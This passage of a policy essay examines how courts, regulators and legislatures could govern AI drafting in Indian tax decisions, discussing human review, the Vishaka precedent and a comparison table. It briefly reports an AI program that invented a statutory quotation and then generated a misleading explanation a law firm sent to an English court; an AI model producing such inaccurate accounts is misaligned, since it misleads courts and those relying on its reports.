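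Better models weaken the arguments for human verification that depend on AI errors, because people reviewing a very accurate system can add more mistakes than they fix. Having people look up citations stays worthwhile for longer, but software connected to an official database may eventually do that reliably too.

The change could be slower than test results suggest. A better model's mistakes are more convincing, and agencies will probably give it harder work. The people affected by decisions will also adapt. Tasioulas mentions that litigants might learn to mislead an AI judge by withholding information or making false claims. Tax advisers could do the same to a department's software, so a model that did well on last year's files could do worse once advisers have learned what it overlooks.

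A model's accuracy does not give it legal authority to decide. If a statute gives a tax officer the power to decide whether evasion was deliberate, a model that agrees with the best officers in 99% of cases still does not have that power. A legislature could give the decision to software, as Australia has done for benefits, but an agency should not make that choice for the legislature by letting officers stop reading the model's drafts.

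Accountability also remains necessary, although an agency can provide it without checking every case if the rule is simple enough. Individual justice is harder to assess. Risk scores could not consider the dying brother, whereas a language model can discuss him at length. If models come to weigh such circumstances as well as good officials do, the practical part of the argument will weaken. More accurate software would still not refute the belief that a person should make certain judgments about another person.

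### What courts can and cannot impose

Courts can act quickly. Gujarat's tax officers had binding instructions a week after the High Court first questioned the order against Faiz Enterprise. A court can also void a decision and punish contempt, which gives a department a strong reason to obey.

Judges see only the cases that people bring, so they usually hear about one bad order and not the many others that the same office issued that month. A court can order a tax department to have competent reviewers, but it cannot readily hire them, reduce their workload or test them by planting errors in the drafts they check. The legislature has to pay for the reviewers.

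In the fifth paragraph of *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court of India wrote that court orders and declarations could not resolve the issue and that doing so would take "Public Policy and enforceable Rules and Regulations", which were already on the way. The draft court regulations the judges seem to have had in mind would probably not cover tax and customs officers.

Contempt is also poorly suited to errors made without deliberate dishonesty. In a footnote, the judges describe an English case from 2026 in which a junior lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons accepted a statutory quotation that the firm's AI program had made up. When the High Court asked about it, the firm sent a misleading explanation that the software had also produced. The English judge rebuked the firm but did not start contempt proceedings, because nobody had been deliberately dishonest. The firm then reported itself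 to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which can investigate how a firm supervises its staff.

### The Vishaka precedent

India's Supreme Court has written detailed rules before when Parliament had not. In 1997 the country had no specific law on sexual harassment at work. Women's groups had gone to the court after a social worker in Rajasthan reported a gang rape. In *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan*, the judges relied on constitutional rights and a United Nations convention that India had ratified. They ordered public and private employers to set up complaints committees. Each committee had to be headed by a woman, and at least half its members had to be women. The guidelines were to bind employers until Parliament passed a law, which it did in 2013.

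The court could issue similar interim rules for officials who use AI, such as a duty to verify every source and keep a record of the check. The objection is that unelected judges would be making law. Judges hear from the parties and a few others, do not have to fund the rules they make, and cannot easily revise a rule that works badly. Interim rules may also reduce the pressure on Parliament to legislate. The Vishaka guidelines lasted 16 years, and in 2012 the Supreme Court was still ordering states to bring their staff rules into line with them.

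The judges in *Vishaka* could defend their rules by saying that they were protecting constitutional rights that Parliament had left without a remedy, and that a statute would override the rules. That defence is weaker for AI, because Indian tax law already requires officers to consider the taxpayer's reply and give reasons. A court that tells officers to read the judgments they cite is mostly spelling out that existing duty, but it would be making policy if it set a maximum number of cases per officer.

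The Gujarat High Court largely avoided the problem by adopting instructions that the tax department had written, but this limited the court to what the department was willing to write.

### Three ways to divide the work

A regulator can act before anyone is harmed. The Supreme Court of India cites the Solicitors Regulation Authority's 2025 approval of Garfield Law, a British law firm that relies on AI. The regulator checked how the firm would control quality and protect confidential information. Garfield's software cannot propose case law, which prevents fake precedents without anyone having to check for them. A court could hardly have arranged this, because it had no dispute to decide.

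In practice, a country could leave the matter to its courts, give a regulator the main role, or pass a law that each agency fills in with detailed rules:

| Division of labour | What it does well | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Courts alone | Void a bad decision and make officials obey | Errors that nobody litigates; staffing and testing of reviewers |
| A regulator, with courts as backstop | Inspect many agencies and set conditions before a system starts | Correcting one person's decision; cases outside the regulator's remit |
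| Legislation with agency-specific rules | Pay for reviewers and say exactly what they must check for each kind of decision | Speed, new tools, and agencies that write lenient rules for themselves |

Suppose an AI draft leaves out a shopkeeper's receipts, and the officer signs a tax demand that is 20,000 rupees too high. The rule against fake precedents does not help the shopkeeper. If the matter is left to the courts, he has to notice the omission and decide whether that amount is worth a lawsuit.

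A regulator that audits the tax department might find that officers often miss receipts, and order the department to change its procedure. This would help future taxpayers, but the tax demand against the shopkeeper would stand unless he appealed or the department reopened old cases. A data protection regulator may have no power over orders against companies, because laws such as the GDPR protect individuals. It may also be slow to act, as critics of Britain's data regulator have complained.

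In a statute like Michigan's, the legislature could make the demand invalid unless an officer had compared the draft with the shopkeeper's documents. The tax department would specify in its own rules which documents to check and what record to keep. The shopkeeper could then ask for the record at an ordinary tax appeal, without having to prove how the software works. This protects him best, provided that the legislature acts and the department doesn't accept a ticked box as a sufficient record. An outside body should therefore approve the department's rules and inspect a sample of its files.

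Legislation is also the slowest of the three, and officers are already using AI, so courts have good reason to impose narrow interim duties, such as opening every cited judgment and comparing the draft with the file. Courts should wait for a legislature to decide how many reviewers to hire and which cases software may decide alone.
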